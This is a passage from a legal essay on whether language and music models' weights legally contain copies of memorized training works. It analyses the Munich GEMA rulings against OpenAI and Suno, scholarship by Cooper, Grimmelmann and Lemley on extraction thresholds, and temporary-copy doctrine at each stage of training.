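A win for Getty would expose distributors to liability for any downloadable model trained abroad on works copied without permission, if the same copying would have infringed in Britain. This would include models that hadn't memorized anything, because the copyright owner wouldn't have to show that any part of a work survived in the weights. The ruling wouldn't reject the claim that training leaves no copy in the model, but that claim would no longer be a defence for people who distribute such models in Britain.

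### A whole text from a short prompt

The Munich court in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the ruling that Wolters Kluwer criticizes, dealt with this kind of case, in which a user gives a song's title, asks for the lyrics, and receives them in full from a chatbot with no web access. The objection about prior knowledge is much weaker here, because the user supplies only a few words and the system supplies the rest.

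A rough calculation shows that the prompt explains little of a model's ability to recite a lyric. A model that has memorized a 300-token lyric might give each correct next token a probability of 0.99, so its chance of reciting the whole lyric without error is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about one in twenty. If the software always picks the most likely token, it will recite the lyric every time. A model trained on the same language and genre, but not on the lyric, might average 0.3 per token, which makes its chance 0.3³⁰⁰, or roughly one in 10¹⁵⁷. Both models receive the same prompt, the song's title, so the difference must come from the weights.

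Bonadio and colleagues reply that such cases are rare and mostly involve works repeated many times across the web. They note that extracting much of the first Harry Potter book in one experiment took thousands of prompts and far more resources than buying it. They would treat regurgitation as an operational risk and handle it with filters and, in exceptional cases, court orders against specific extraction behaviour. They add that memorizing one work doesn't mean the model has kept its whole corpus. That is right, but it doesn't answer the claim that the model contains a copy of a lyric it has memorized.

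They also say that nobody can reliably tell from the weights in advance which works a model has memorized, so "the proof lies solely in the output". That is a sound point about proof, but it doesn't show that the weights contain no copy. An unlabelled cassette can hold a recording even though nobody can tell what is on it without playing it.

Haviv and colleagues are in a better position because they don't make the general claim that training leaves no copy in the model. They want a test that, like a PDF reader, adds no knowledge of its own. Prompting with only a title comes close to meeting that standard, so their approach could accept that this model holds this lyric while still doubting the same claim about works that the model reproduces only when prompted with long quotations.

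Bonadio and colleagues keep the general claim that training leaves no copy in the model, and argue that users, not providers, are responsible for what a chatbot generates. Together, these positions leave the songwriter with no claim against the company that trained the model, either for its weights or for its answers. According to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*, an adviser to the EU's highest court has rejected at least part of this by suggesting that Google could be liable for infringing Gemini responses.

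If providers are liable for outputs, authors lose less under a rule that covers only outputs. A provider that runs its own chatbot can block the lyric, as Stability blocked the prompts in Getty's case. But a developer that publishes its weights can't filter what the model produces on someone else's computer. The songwriter would then have to pursue users one at a time, unless the law also treats the downloaded weights as a copy.

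## The view that a model which has memorized a work is a copy of it

Cooper and Grimmelmann argue that American law already treats a model's weights as a copy of the song if the model has memorized it. Their argument applies to each work separately, so a model that can recite a lyric is a copy of that lyric, but not of the many other lyrics in its training data that nobody could reconstruct from it. The argument therefore doesn't lead to the result that Bonadio and colleagues fear, that every model is a copy of all its training data.

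A court in Munich has since reached the same conclusion under German and EU law, first about OpenAI's language models and then about a music generator.

### The American definition, applied to weights

The Copyright Act requires a copy to be a material object, but the work can be fixed in it by any method "now known or later developed".

A weights file is data, but the disk or memory chip that holds it is a physical object. American courts already treat other files this way. In *Perfect 10*, the Ninth Circuit held that an image stored on a server is a copy, and a language model is stored on the same kind of disk.

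The work must also stay in the object for more than a transitory duration. Released weights can stay on a disk unchanged for years, so a developer can't argue, as Cablevision did about its buffers, that the work is there too briefly to count. Even the working copy of the weights in GPU memory often stays there for hours, while the software that the Ninth Circuit treated as a copy in *MAI* may have been in RAM for only several minutes.

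The remaining requirement is that a machine can reproduce the work from the object. A model that has memorized a work meets this requirement under Cooper and Grimmelmann's definition of memorization, which requires that someone can reconstruct the text from the model. Once a copyright owner proves memorization, the legal conclusion needs little further argument. The hard questions are then factual ones about what text the model can return and whether that text came from the weights.

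On this view, the encoding is irrelevant because the statute accepts any method of fixing a work. A weights file contains billions of numbers and no recognisable words, but a compact disc also shows only microscopic pits. Cooper and Grimmelmann complain that lawyers use words like "features", "patterns" and "statistical correlations" to avoid looking at how a model represents its training data. They write that all useful models learn something about that data and that memorization differs only in degree.

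They point out that a copy isn't necessarily an infringing copy, and they take no position on how courts should decide the pending lawsuits. A developer could still win on fair use, but it would have to justify keeping and distributing the copy for as long as the model is in use, as well as the copying it did during training.

### The prompt and the toothpick

When the Times published its examples of copied articles, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated ChatGPT into producing them. The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the lawsuit by comparing the chatbot to a toothpick and proposing to sue the toothpick company. He said that if you measure a toothpick from exactly the right point, in the right unit, and translate the number into English, you can find any message, including the day's lead article in the Times.

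The toothpick joke works only because the person measuring supplies the article. Even measured to the width of an atom, a toothpick's length could take only a few hundred million values, enough to specify about six letters. The rest of the article would have to come from the choice of unit and the rules for translating the length into text, which together would need to be about as long as the article. The toothpick would also yield a recipe as readily as a Times investigation. Cooper and Grimmelmann point out that a model is better at producing some outputs than others, which distinguishes it from general-purpose copying equipment such as a video recorder.

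Proponents of this view also stress that memorization happens during training, before any user types anything, and that regurgitation results from it. A hostile user can expose what the model has memorized but doesn't put it in the model. How much a model memorizes depends on the developer's choices of data and training method. A developer can filter the outputs, but it can also retrain the model to memorize less.

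OpenAI's objection still has some merit when the user types a long passage to get the next one, because a long prompt narrows down what could plausibly follow. The Times's prompts ranged from a sentence to several paragraphs. This problem mostly did not arise in the Munich case, because the prompts contained almost none of the text that the model produced.

### Nine song lyrics

The Munich Regional Court I (LG München I) held on 11 November 2025 that OpenAI's models 4 and 4o contained copies of the lyrics to nine songs (*Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). GEMA, the German society that licenses music for composers, lyricists and publishers, had sued two OpenAI companies on 13 November 2024, according to MediaLaws' *Gema v. OpenAI*.

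The nine songs, familiar to most Germans, were Kristina Bach's "Atemlos", "36 Grad" by four writers, Herbert Grönemeyer's "Bochum" and "Männer", Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken", Jan Vetter's "Junge", and Rolf Zuckowski's "Es schneit", "In der Weihnachtsbäckerei" and "Wie schön, dass du geboren bist". OpenAI did not dispute that it had trained the models on all of them.

GEMA's lawyers asked the chatbot for a song's lyrics by title, or for its chorus and then its first and second verses. Without searching the web, the chatbot reproduced so much of five of the lyrics that the judges had no doubt they recognised them. For the other four, it got one part right and invented much of the rest. For example, it gave the 25-word chorus of "36 Grad" word for word and then made up a first verse.

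Some of the questions went to custom versions of the chatbot that GEMA's lawyers had set up as experts on song lyrics. OpenAI said this setup and repeated testing had provoked the outputs. But telling a chatbot that it knows every lyric doesn't give it the text of any song.

To show how easily a user could manipulate the output, OpenAI gave the chatbot a riddle of thirteen small tasks. One was to give a synonym for "without breath", another was to multiply six by six, and the last was to name an electrical device with blades that moves air. Together, the answers formed lines from the choruses of "Atemlos" and "36 Grad". The riddle closely resembled Cowen's toothpick, since whoever wrote it had to know the lines already. The judges thought the riddle supported GEMA's case, because GEMA's own questions were nothing like it.

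### How the court inferred memorization

The judges inferred memorization without examining the weights. They relied on undisputed training on the lyrics, very simple prompts, and outputs that closely matched the originals. The lyrics were too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence. Like Cooper and Grimmelmann, whose essay they cited, they treated the prompt as a way of proving memorization, not its cause.

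Meese (2025) writes in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction* that this comparison would be enough even without knowledge of the training data. But the judgment, more cautiously, accepts the comparison where the training data are known. Otherwise, it says, researchers measure how certain the model is of each word, because a model is usually very certain of text it has memorized. A publisher who can't show that a developer trained on its article would therefore need more than a matching output.

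The court's finding goes further than the evidence on one point. The judges wrote that the models had taken over the lyrics completely, but for four of the songs the outputs show only that the models had memorized a chorus or a few lines. GEMA blamed the errors on the randomness in choosing each word. This may be right, but a model that had memorized only the chorus would also be expected to invent verses. The outcome would be the same either way, because the judges found that each reproduced passage, the shortest of which had fifteen words, was original enough for copyright to protect it.

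### Compressed files

German courts regard any physical fixation of a work as a reproduction if it can make the work perceptible to the human senses, directly or indirectly. OpenAI argued that its weights failed this test because nobody could identify the data that represented a particular lyric. It said people could identify such data in every earlier technology, even when the data were in fragments.

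The judges replied by comparing the weights with compressed files. An MP3 is much smaller than the original recording because it leaves out sound that people can't hear. The judges noted that saving music as an MP3 is a reproduction under the CJEU's case law, so a copy doesn't have to contain everything in the original.

They also mentioned progressive JPEG files, which store a rough version of the whole image first and then add finer detail in later passes, so no single stretch of the file contains one corner of the picture. A photograph saved this way is still a copy. By the same reasoning, it doesn't matter that training spreads a lyric across many parameters, since all of them are in the model.

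Some commentators, and later the music generator Suno, relied on CJEU rulings that require something precise and objectively identifiable, including one that refused copyright protection to the taste of a cheese. The Munich judges answered that this requirement determines whether something is a work, not whether someone has copied it.

The comparison with compressed files has limits. A JPEG encodes one picture, and any standard viewer will display it. Training produces a single set of weights from an enormous number of texts, most of which nobody can recover from the model, and each weight contributes to many different outputs. Nobody decides in advance which texts the model will retain. A copyright owner therefore has to prove memorization for each work, whereas playing an MP3 is enough to show what it contains. The comparison doesn't prove memorization, but it does answer the objection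 that scattered or incomplete data can't be a copy.

### Learned probabilities or storage

Some critics say that the court mistook learned probabilities for storage. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* makes this objection, and TechnoLlama's blog post *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI* also objects to the word "storage". OpenAI had argued similarly at trial that the model contains no probabilities linking one word to the next, because these form only when the software processes a user's input.

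The judges declined to decide how memorization works in detail, or whether "storing" is the right word for it. They thought it was enough that the model could generate sequences of tokens that recognisably reproduce the lyrics. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*, a law firm's summary, also presents this as the central point, along with the court's view that it doesn't matter if the lyrics exist in the model only as probability values.

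OpenAI is right that the software calculates the probabilities when someone uses the model, but the user's prompt doesn't change the weights. Neither side in the Suno case disputed that a model of this type always gives the same probabilities for the same input, and that chance enters only afterwards, when the software chooses among the likely tokens. A compact disc player also has to calculate the sound from the numbers on the disc, yet the song is on the disc before anyone plays it.

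The contrast between probabilities and storage is also weaker than the objection assumes. The shortest code for an event with probability *p* takes about log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a model that predicts a text well can also be used to compress it. Encoding the 300-token lyric from the earlier calculation exactly takes about 521 bits with a model that gives each correct token a probability of 0.3. With a model that gives each one 0.99, it takes four or five bits, less than a single letter takes up in an ordinary text file.

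The calculation also partly supports the objection. As the probabilities fall, the saving shrinks gradually, so there is no natural boundary between learning a songwriter's style and retaining the words of a song. "Storage" is also misleading if it suggests that the model keeps a separate file for each lyric. But when the model returns a lyric almost whole in response to its title, calling the numbers "probabilities" only describes how the model encodes the lyric and doesn't show that the lyric is absent.

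### The exceptions

OpenAI also argued that if the weights did contain copies, the German version of the TDM exception, § 44b of the Copyright Act, excused them. The judges divided the life of a model into preparing the training data, training, and use. They accepted that the exception applies to AI and covers copies made while preparing the data, because those copies serve only to extract information that copyright doesn't protect.

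The judges held that the exception doesn't cover a memorized lyric. It covers reproductions made for text and data mining, and a lyric left in the finished model doesn't serve any further analysis. OpenAI had said the memorization was unintended. The judges also refused to extend the exception by analogy, because authors would lose control over copies of their actual words and receive nothing in return.

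The judges added that if developers can't prevent memorization with current technology, the exception doesn't cover training on protected works. OpenAI had told the court that it could not entirely prevent its models from producing training data. A later court could take the judges' remark to mean that the exception almost never covers training a large language model, even though the same judges said it applies in principle. CMS thinks it remains unclear how far the exception covers copying directly connected with training.

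The court also rejected OpenAI's other defences. The exception for research organizations didn't apply because OpenAI had not claimed to reinvest all its profits in research or to be acting under a public mandate. The court found that lyricists do not agree to AI training just because their words appear online, since the judges did not consider training a normal use that authors should expect.

The judges did not rule on § 44a, Germany's version of the temporary-copy exception, and the judgment doesn't list it among OpenAI's defences. They cited the EU provision it implements only to support their view that exceptions should leave room for new technology. But they said that duration is irrelevant to whether something is a reproduction, and cited the CJEU's ruling on the fragments held in Mrs Murphy's satellite decoder.

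The court found for GEMA on the copies in the model and in the chatbot's answers, but rejected its claim that the invented verses violated the songwriters' personality rights. GEMA had asked for a reference to the CJEU, which the judges thought unnecessary. The judgment isn't final, because an appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court. Simmons & Simmons' *GEMA v Suno AI* (2026) still described the case as under appeal on 19 August 2026. OpenAI had estimated at trial that an appeal hearing would take about eighteen months.

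### Six compositions

GEMA's second case was against Suno, an American company whose software generates songs from a user's instructions. The same chamber of judges decided it on 31 July 2026 (LG München I, 2026). The case concerned the music of "Atemlos durch die Nacht", "Rasputin", "Big in Japan", "Forever Young" and "Daddy Cool", and the chorus of "Mambo No. 5". Suno had bypassed a technical measure against downloading to get the recordings from YouTube, and had trained its model in the United States.

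The court prohibited four acts:

1. Reproducing the works in the United States to train a music-generating model.
2. Reproducing them in Germany by storing them in such a model, as parameters or other data structures.
3. Communicating them to the public in Germany by offering the model, or an application that uses it.
4. Reproducing adaptations of the works in the generator's output and communicating them to the public.

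The first prohibition attracted the most attention because a German court was ruling on copying in America. Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* notes that only collecting societies can bring such a claim in Germany, and only where there is a link to a German case. The judges applied American law to the copying and, according to PPC Land's *Suno loses GEMA case as Munich court sets 250 000 euro penalty*, held that fair use did not excuse it.

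The second prohibition doesn't depend on the first. Suno serves German users from servers in Germany, so the court could find that the model's presence there infringed German copyright, wherever Suno had trained it. Even if a higher court found the American training lawful, the copy on the German servers would still need its own justification. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the TDM exception did not provide one. Suno relied on the temporary-copy exception for copies of generated songs that remained for a few minutes on servers and in users' memory, not for the weights. The English court in *Getty Images v. Stability AI* had no copy in the weights to consider, because the claimant accepted that they held none of its photographs.

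GEMA's staff typed in the original lyrics, the title and a musical style such as "Schlager" or "Latino Pop", but gave no instructions about melody or harmony. Suno argued that the words dictated the rhythm and the shape of the melody. The judges disagreed because a composer can set the same words as a slow ballad or a fast dance tune. GEMA was claiming only that Suno had copied the music, which the user had not supplied. The judges also cited a study in which nonsense words with the sound and rhyme of a real lyric led Suno's model to produce music very close to the original song.

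Suno argued that its model didn't have enough space to store even 1% of its training data. The judges thought this irrelevant, because GEMA claimed only that six works were in the model. They also refused to appoint an expert to determine whether the model had memorized those works, partly because Suno had offered no plausible alternative explanation. Suno came close to describing how memorization happens when it said that its training data can contain several versions of a song, which strengthens the link between details such as the title or lyrics and the song's musical properties.

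The judges also loosened their definition of memorization. In the OpenAI case they had described it as a complete takeover of the training data. Now they explained that a takeover could be "complete" if the model had taken over at least some of the content as well as patterns and correlations, even without the whole work or an exact copy. The new wording better fits the partly invented lyrics in the first case, and it suits music because converting sound into tokens deliberately discards detail. But it also makes it harder to distinguish a memorized melody from a learned style.

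The weakest part of GEMA's evidence was how it selected the outputs. Its staff entered the prompt for "Atemlos durch die Nacht" 176 times and the one for "Big in Japan" 124 times, and GEMA then submitted, for each song, the output that showed the infringement most clearly. The repeated attempts can't explain the result as luck, because if a melody had a one-in-a-million chance of appearing by accident, 176 attempts would raise the odds only to about one in 5,700. But one chosen output is little evidence of how often the model reproduces the song. The judges held that memorization doesn't depend on the same prompt always giving the same result. On that reasoning, a melody that appears once in a hundred attempts could be just as much a copy as one that appears every time.

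## The view that it depends on how easily the work can be got out

American courts may be less willing than the Munich court to find a copy in a model that outputs a work only some of the time. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models*, predict that these courts will find a copy of a work in a model only if someone can extract the work with relatively little effort. They call their conclusion tentative and dislike it as policy.

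Mark Lemley is a law professor at Stanford, and A. Feder Cooper is the Yale computer scientist who wrote the earlier essay with Grimmelmann. Lemley discloses in the article that he has represented defendants in some of the cases it discusses, including *Andersen v. Stability AI*, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, and that he had no clients as of July 2026. The disclosure matters more for the article's proposals, which would help developers, than for its prediction, under which some models would infringe unless fair use excused them.

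No American court has yet decided whether a model contains the works it can reproduce. Some plaintiffs have claimed more broadly that a model is a derivative work of everything in its training data, and courts have generally rejected that claim.

### Why the statute doesn't settle it

Read literally, the Copyright Act's definition of "fixed" covers only an embodiment made "by or under the authority of the author". A pirated copy would therefore not be fixed, so it wouldn't be a copy and couldn't infringe. Courts have ignored this flaw. Lemley and Cooper conclude that judges can't rely on the definition's plain meaning and may have to consider the law's purpose.

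The flaw in the definition concerns who authorized an embodiment. Models raise a different problem, because the definition requires that people can perceive or reproduce the work but doesn't specify how reliably. Lemley and Cooper think the work must be stored in the computer, and that the mere potential to generate it isn't enough.

### Gardens, video games and word processors

Earlier technologies seldom raised this problem because they gave the same result each time. Even a JPEG that has lost detail shows the same picture whenever someone opens it. A model's weights are just as stable, but the software usually chooses each token partly by chance, so the same prompt can return a passage from a novel today and something else tomorrow.

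The closest precedents Lemley and Cooper find are about gardens and video games. In *Kelley v. Chicago Park District* (2011), the Seventh Circuit held that a garden wasn't fixed because its appearance varies too much to give a court anything stable to compare. The case was about whether a garden can be copyrighted, but the Act uses the same definition of fixation for infringement. Lemley and Cooper think the court went too far, since people design gardens with blueprints and get roughly what they planned. *Kelley* is also hard for developers to rely on, because a garden itself changes, while a model's weights stay the same and only its outputs vary.

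In *Stern v. Kaufman* (1982), the Second Circuit held that a video game's display was fixed even though it varied with each player, because many of its sights and their order stayed the same in every play. In *Micro Star v. FormGen* (1998), the Ninth Circuit held that new map files for a game infringed, although they contained none of its pictures and only specified which ones the game should show. That ruling seems to help authors, since it suggests that instructions for producing protected material can infringe. Lemley and Cooper distinguish the case because the game's pictures were already stored in the computer and players could only combine them.

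*No Man's Sky*, a game that generates planets partly at random as the player reaches them, is harder to classify. Nobody has litigated the point, but Lemley and Cooper expect a court to say that a planet doesn't exist in the game until the player arrives.

Microsoft Word is at the other extreme. It supplies every letter needed to write *Hamlet* but doesn't contain the play, because the user would have to type all of it. Lemley and Cooper therefore consider how much information the user must put in to get the work out. This is a more useful guide than whether the output varies. A model that recites a lyric when given its title is much more like a filing system than a word processor, even if it sometimes gets the lyric wrong.

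### From *Harry Potter* to *Sandman Slim*

Given a short snippet of the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B can produce a near-exact copy of the whole book, and it does so every time if the text is generated without randomness. Lemley and Cooper think a court would probably find that the model contains a copy of the book, or at least near-perfect blueprints for one. Meta also trained Llama on Richard Kadrey's novel *Sandman Slim*, but the same procedure produced no near-verbatim text from it. Lemley and Cooper think the model contains no copy of that novel in any meaningful legal sense, at least on the evidence of current methods.

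The disputed cases are works that a model reproduces only after hundreds or thousands of attempts. If a prompt returns a passage once in 1,000 tries, few people would say that the other 999 answers were stored in the model, because it would then have to hold more texts than there are atoms in the observable universe. Lemley and Cooper argue that if the software creates those answers on the fly, it seems wrong to treat the infringing one differently. On this view, the model holds only the ingredients of the passage.

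Lemley and Cooper acknowledge a problem with this argument. The memorized passage might have a probability of one in 1,000, while each of the other answers has a probability of one in 100 million. That gap exists because the model was trained on the passage, so the passage isn't just another possible answer. In an earlier essay, Cooper and Grimmelmann asked only whether the probability was high enough to rule out coincidence. Lemley and Cooper accept this as a test of memorization but think a legal copy requires more.

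The Act's wording gives this view limited support. Its supporters rely partly on the Act's duration requirement, since text the model generates exists only briefly in the computer's memory. But an author who says the model is a copy objects to the weights, which can last for years. A work that is hard to get out can still be stored, as a recording is on a scratched compact disc that plays properly once in 1,000 attempts.

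### What Lemley and Cooper would change

If a model contains a copy, making or downloading it is prima facie infringement, even if nobody sees the copied text. A company that publishes its weights faces more liability risk than one that keeps them on its servers, because every download makes another copy. Lemley and Cooper think this makes little sense as policy, since publishing a model doesn't make it more objectionable. They would prefer a rule based on whether the model produces infringing output.

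They would ideally like Congress to delete "reproduced" from the phrase "perceived, reproduced, or otherwise communicated", so that copyright covered only copies that reach people. They don't recommend trying, because they fear that industry lobbying would make the Act worse. The deletion also might not be enough. Someone who gets *Harry Potter* from Llama and reads it on a screen has perceived the book with the aid of a machine, so the model could still be a copy under the remaining words.

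They also suggest that judges could extend the cases on streaming buffers. In their view, those courts were applying the principle that a copy isn't fixed if it is brief, made only to deliver something else, and impossible for anyone to perceive or use in itself. They concede that weights last much longer than buffers. This is a serious obstacle in the Second Circuit, where Cablevision's buffer copies weren't considered fixed only because they were so brief. The Fourth Circuit's reasoning in *CoStar* is closer to the principle, but the defendant there was carrying its subscribers' data, whereas a developer uses the weights for its own business. Better support comes from a 2013 case about a video site, in which the Ninth Circuit remarked that merely storing material nobody could access is unlikely to infringe.

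Another proposal is to treat a copy that people can't practically extract as trivial, or *de minimis*. Courts sometimes excuse a film that shows a whole artwork so briefly in the background that an ordinary viewer wouldn't notice it. Lemley and Cooper would apply the same idea to text that takes 1,000 attempts to extract, or that a chatbot's safeguards keep from users. They acknowledge that this would extend the doctrine and cite a study that found the *de minimis* defence usually fails.

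Fair use requires no such extension. If a memorized passage never appears in an answer and only influences new writing, Lemley and Cooper think many of the arguments for excusing training would also excuse the copy in the weights. They note, however, that developers sell access to the model but not to the training data. Commercial use has counted more heavily against defendants since a 2023 Supreme Court ruling on Andy Warhol's portraits of the musician Prince.

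### How many attempts count as easy

Lemley and Cooper treat a single prompt as easy and thousands of attempts as probably too many, but they don't say where they would draw the line. GEMA's 176 attempts to get "Atemlos durch die Nacht" from Suno's model would fall between the two.

The number of attempts needed also depends on how the software chooses tokens. Suppose a model gives each correct token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.87. If the software chooses at random according to these probabilities, it will produce the whole passage about once in 1,000 attempts. If it always takes the most likely token, it will produce the passage every time. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that methods without randomness can often extract passages whose probability is only 0.1%. Their example of a work that takes 1,000 tries could therefore fall on either side of the line.

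*Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026), a technical paper that Lemley co-wrote, defines the threshold more precisely. A passage is extractably memorized if there is good evidence that the model memorized it and a fixed procedure is nearly certain to produce it within a realistic number of queries. Under the paper's illustrative thresholds of 100,000 queries and a 95% chance of success, the definition would include a passage that appears about once in 33,000 attempts, which Lemley and Cooper's legal test would probably exclude. The query limit greatly affects the result. In Llama 3.1 70B, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* is extractable word for word within 100,000 queries, but the evidence supports memorization of 68.5%.

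The number of attempts is also a poor measure of effort. A program that sends 1,000 queries a second would finish 100,000 in under two minutes, while a person typing the same prompt would give up long before reaching that number.

A vague threshold need not make the test unworkable, since courts have managed for decades without defining "transitory duration" in seconds. But a developer can't easily find out which works its model will reproduce, whereas it can measure how long a buffer holds a copy. Lemley and Cooper report that testing about 0.1% of the roughly 200,000 books in one dataset took more than a year of GPU time. TechnoLlama's test avoids the problem because it depends only on whether the model is capable of reproducing the work. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Munich court in the OpenAI case likewise rejected the objection that the chatbot's answers vary.

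### Whose skill is the measure

Lemley and Cooper don't specify whose effort counts. They rely on the best current research methods when considering what a model contains, but think of ordinary users when considering whether a copy is trivial. Those users probably wouldn't try 1,000 times to get a text they could find elsewhere.

The difference affects even the researchers' clearest example, *Harry Potter*. The prompt was short, but they had downloaded the weights and used a special search method to choose the words of the output. A chatbot customer normally can't choose that method.

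The Act's reference to perceiving a work "with the aid of a machine or device" supports judging by what an expert can get out, since it doesn't require the machine to be one that ordinary people own. The old Australian rule in *Stevens v. Sony* depended on what a player could get out of the console without extra hardware. That was closer to judging by what an ordinary user can get out, but Parliament abandoned the rule.

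A different drawback of using an expert as the measure is that an expert can find a prompt that makes a model produce text it never memorized. Cooper and colleagues used an automated search to find prompts that made Llama 2 13B output a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. The same method made it output a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. They therefore compare each result with similar text that the model can't have seen, and count a passage as memorized only if the model is more likely to produce it than the comparison text. This prevents text that came from the expert's prompt from being counted as memorized, but a court would still have to decide how much expertise extraction can require and still be "easy".

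### New techniques and output filters

If ease of extraction determines whether a model is a copy, a model could become one as soon as somebody publishes a better technique. Cooper and colleagues have already described a search method that can extract low-probability passages with about as much computation as 20 ordinary attempts. Each such advance makes more works easy to extract and brings the test closer to Cooper and Grimmelmann's view that any memorized work is a copy.

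One reply is that a new technique only reveals what was already there. Lemley and Cooper argue that memorized text is in the weights whether or not anyone can extract it, and they treat the legal question as one of evidence. On this reading, someone who downloaded a model in 2024 could learn in 2026 that the download had been a copy all along. But they also conclude that whether a model contains a copy depends on the state of extraction research. These positions are hard to reconcile. If extraction is only evidence, a work that is hard to extract today may still be a copy, whereas if ease of extraction is part of the definition, the same file can be lawful one year and infringing the next.

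Lemley and Cooper cite researchers who gave a model further training on some books and could then extract others from its earlier training. That suggests the text was in the original weights, but the researchers had to change those weights to get it out. A court would have to decide whether this counts as extracting the work from the original model.

An output filter leaves the weights unchanged, so it shouldn't remove a copy from the model. It matters to Lemley and Cooper because it could make the copy trivial by keeping the text from users. The same weights might then be harmless behind a company's filter but infringing once someone downloads them to a laptop. If the company later removed the filter, it could lose its defence without altering the model.

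## Whether the copies made in training are temporary in law

Even if nothing of a text remains in a model's weights, the developer had to copy the text to train the model, and the copyright owner can sue over that copying alone. A developer who relies on the rules about temporary copies has to apply them to each stage of training separately, because an article like the taxi investigation may spend years in a corpus but only seconds in a graphics processor.

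### Stored text

In the United States, a corpus that stays on disk for years is a copy under every appeals court's reading of "transitory duration", and so are the token files made from it.

In the EU, a training corpus usually fails the first condition of Article 5(1), that the copy be temporary, because developers keep the corpus for later models with no planned date for deleting it. It probably also fails the fifth condition, that the copy have no independent economic significance, because a corpus that the developer can sell or use to train a second model has value beyond any single use.

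A developer could make a stronger argument for the token files if a script writes them just before an 80-day training run and erases them as soon as the run ends, without anyone's involvement. The developer could then say that the run is the technological process, that training needs the files throughout, and that their deletion is automatic. The CJEU accepted on similar grounds that Infopaq's image files might be transient, and it set no maximum time. But the argument fails if an engineer can decide to keep the files for the next model.

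### A few seconds in a graphics processor

The batch in GPU memory is the developer's best candidate for a temporary copy. Developers seldom publish timings, but we can estimate how long a batch stays there. For example, training on 15 trillion tokens in batches of 16 million takes about 940,000 steps. If the run lasts 80 days, each step takes about 7.4 seconds, and then the next batch overwrites the previous one.

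American courts have not settled whether a copy that lasts seven seconds is temporary. Seven seconds is about six times as long as Cablevision's longer buffer held data, and much shorter than the several minutes that the Second Circuit assumed the copy in *MAI* lasted. The Second Circuit also relied on automatic overwriting, which happens here too. A publisher would answer that the processor holds the whole article, not just a small part of it. In the Fourth Circuit, the developer would face another difficulty, because the protection for data in transit covers companies that carry other people's material, and a developer is supplying data to its own machines.

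Training works badly if similar texts arrive together, so the software often also loads a large pool of texts into ordinary RAM, outside the graphics processor, and draws from it at random. Suppose 1,000 machines each take two texts per step from their own pool of 1,000. On average a text waits 500 steps, or about an hour, and a text that a company keeps in RAM for an hour for its own use is probably a copy in all three circuits. With a pool of ten texts the wait would be about 37 seconds, but the texts would be less well mixed. The legal result could therefore depend on the pool size, which an engineer chose for reasons unrelated to copyright.

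A model that takes in 8,000 tokens at a time would receive a 130,000-token novel in about 16 pieces scattered through the training run, so no batch need hold the whole novel. Splitting the novel this way probably doesn't help the developer. Each piece is thousands of words long, and the CJEU has said that eleven words can amount to a reproduction. In Cablevision, the Second Circuit counted every second of a programme that passed through the buffers, not only the part they held at any one moment.

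The batch meets the first three EU conditions fairly easily, so the dispute is about the other two. The batch is temporary, the software overwrites it without human help, and a processor must hold the text to compute with it.

One condition of the EU's temporary-copy exception is that the copy's sole purpose be a lawful use. Developers can cite the second *Infopaq* ruling, in which copies that helped employees summarize articles served a lawful use because no law stops people from summarizing. No law stops people from counting word patterns either. The EU legislature seems to have held a similar view, because the preamble to the 2019 copyright directive says that the exception continues to apply to text and data mining that makes no copies beyond the exception's scope.

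The publisher's best reply is that a batch that helps to put a lasting copy of the article into the weights does more than enable a lawful analysis. The developer can say that memorization is an unwanted effect and that the condition concerns purpose. But in the first *Infopaq* ruling, one lasting copy at the end of the process, the printed cover sheet, was enough to make the publishers' consent necessary for the whole process. A memorized article in the weights looks a lot like that cover sheet. On this reasoning, the exception could protect the batches for a text that the model did not memorize and fail for one that it did, although the developer handled both identically.

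The remaining condition is that the temporary copies have no independent economic significance. Nobody sells a batch or uses it twice, and any profit the developer makes comes from the model. Since the CJEU asks whether someone profits from exploiting the temporary copies themselves, the developer has the better argument on the wording. Its position is weaker on the rule that the copying mustn't change the work, because turning an article into adjustments to billions of numbers goes well beyond what Infopaq did.

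### Checkpoints and finished weights

Checkpoints and final weights contain a copy of the article only if the model has memorized it. If no trace of the article can be recovered, a court has no copy whose duration it could measure, unless it accepts the broad claim that a model copies everything it learned from.

In American law, a checkpoint that contains a memorized text is not too brief to count as a copy, because even one kept for three hours outlasts the software copy in *MAI*. In EU law, the answer depends on how the developer manages its checkpoints. Training software can keep only the latest few and erase older ones automatically. These rolling copies resemble a browser's cache, which the CJEU accepted because the web works less efficiently without it. Training likewise recovers from crashes much less efficiently without checkpoints. This reasoning does not cover a checkpoint that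 engineers set aside for comparison or further training.

The final weights fail several of the conditions for temporary copies, since they aren't temporary and are what the developer sells. The Munich court denied OpenAI the TDM exception for a similar reason. According to MediaLaws, it found that the memorized lyrics were neither temporary nor limited to what was strictly necessary for the mining.

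Wyczik, in *Lost in (incidental) memorization*, objects that the ruling treated incidental memorization and the temporary copies inherent in training as infringements, which he thinks stretches the meaning of reproduction. On memorization, he disagrees with the court about what a copy is. His complaint about temporary copies is harder to support, since the judges accepted that the TDM exception covers the copies made in preparing training data, and their orders against OpenAI concerned lyrics that stayed in the finished models.

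| Stage | US duration test | The EU's five conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Copy | Fails: usually not temporary, and valuable in itself |
| Token files | Copy | Fails if anyone can keep or reuse them; otherwise arguable |
| Pool of texts in RAM | Copy if texts wait for minutes or longer | Meets the first three; lawful use and economic value disputed |
| Batch in GPU memory | Undecided at several seconds | Same as for the pool |
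| Checkpoint with a memorized text | Copy | Arguable if software soon erases it; fails if kept |
| Final weights with a memorized text | Copy | Fails: lasting, and the product itself |

### Training without storing anything

The table suggests an obvious way out. A developer could fetch pages from the web, feed them straight into training and keep nothing.

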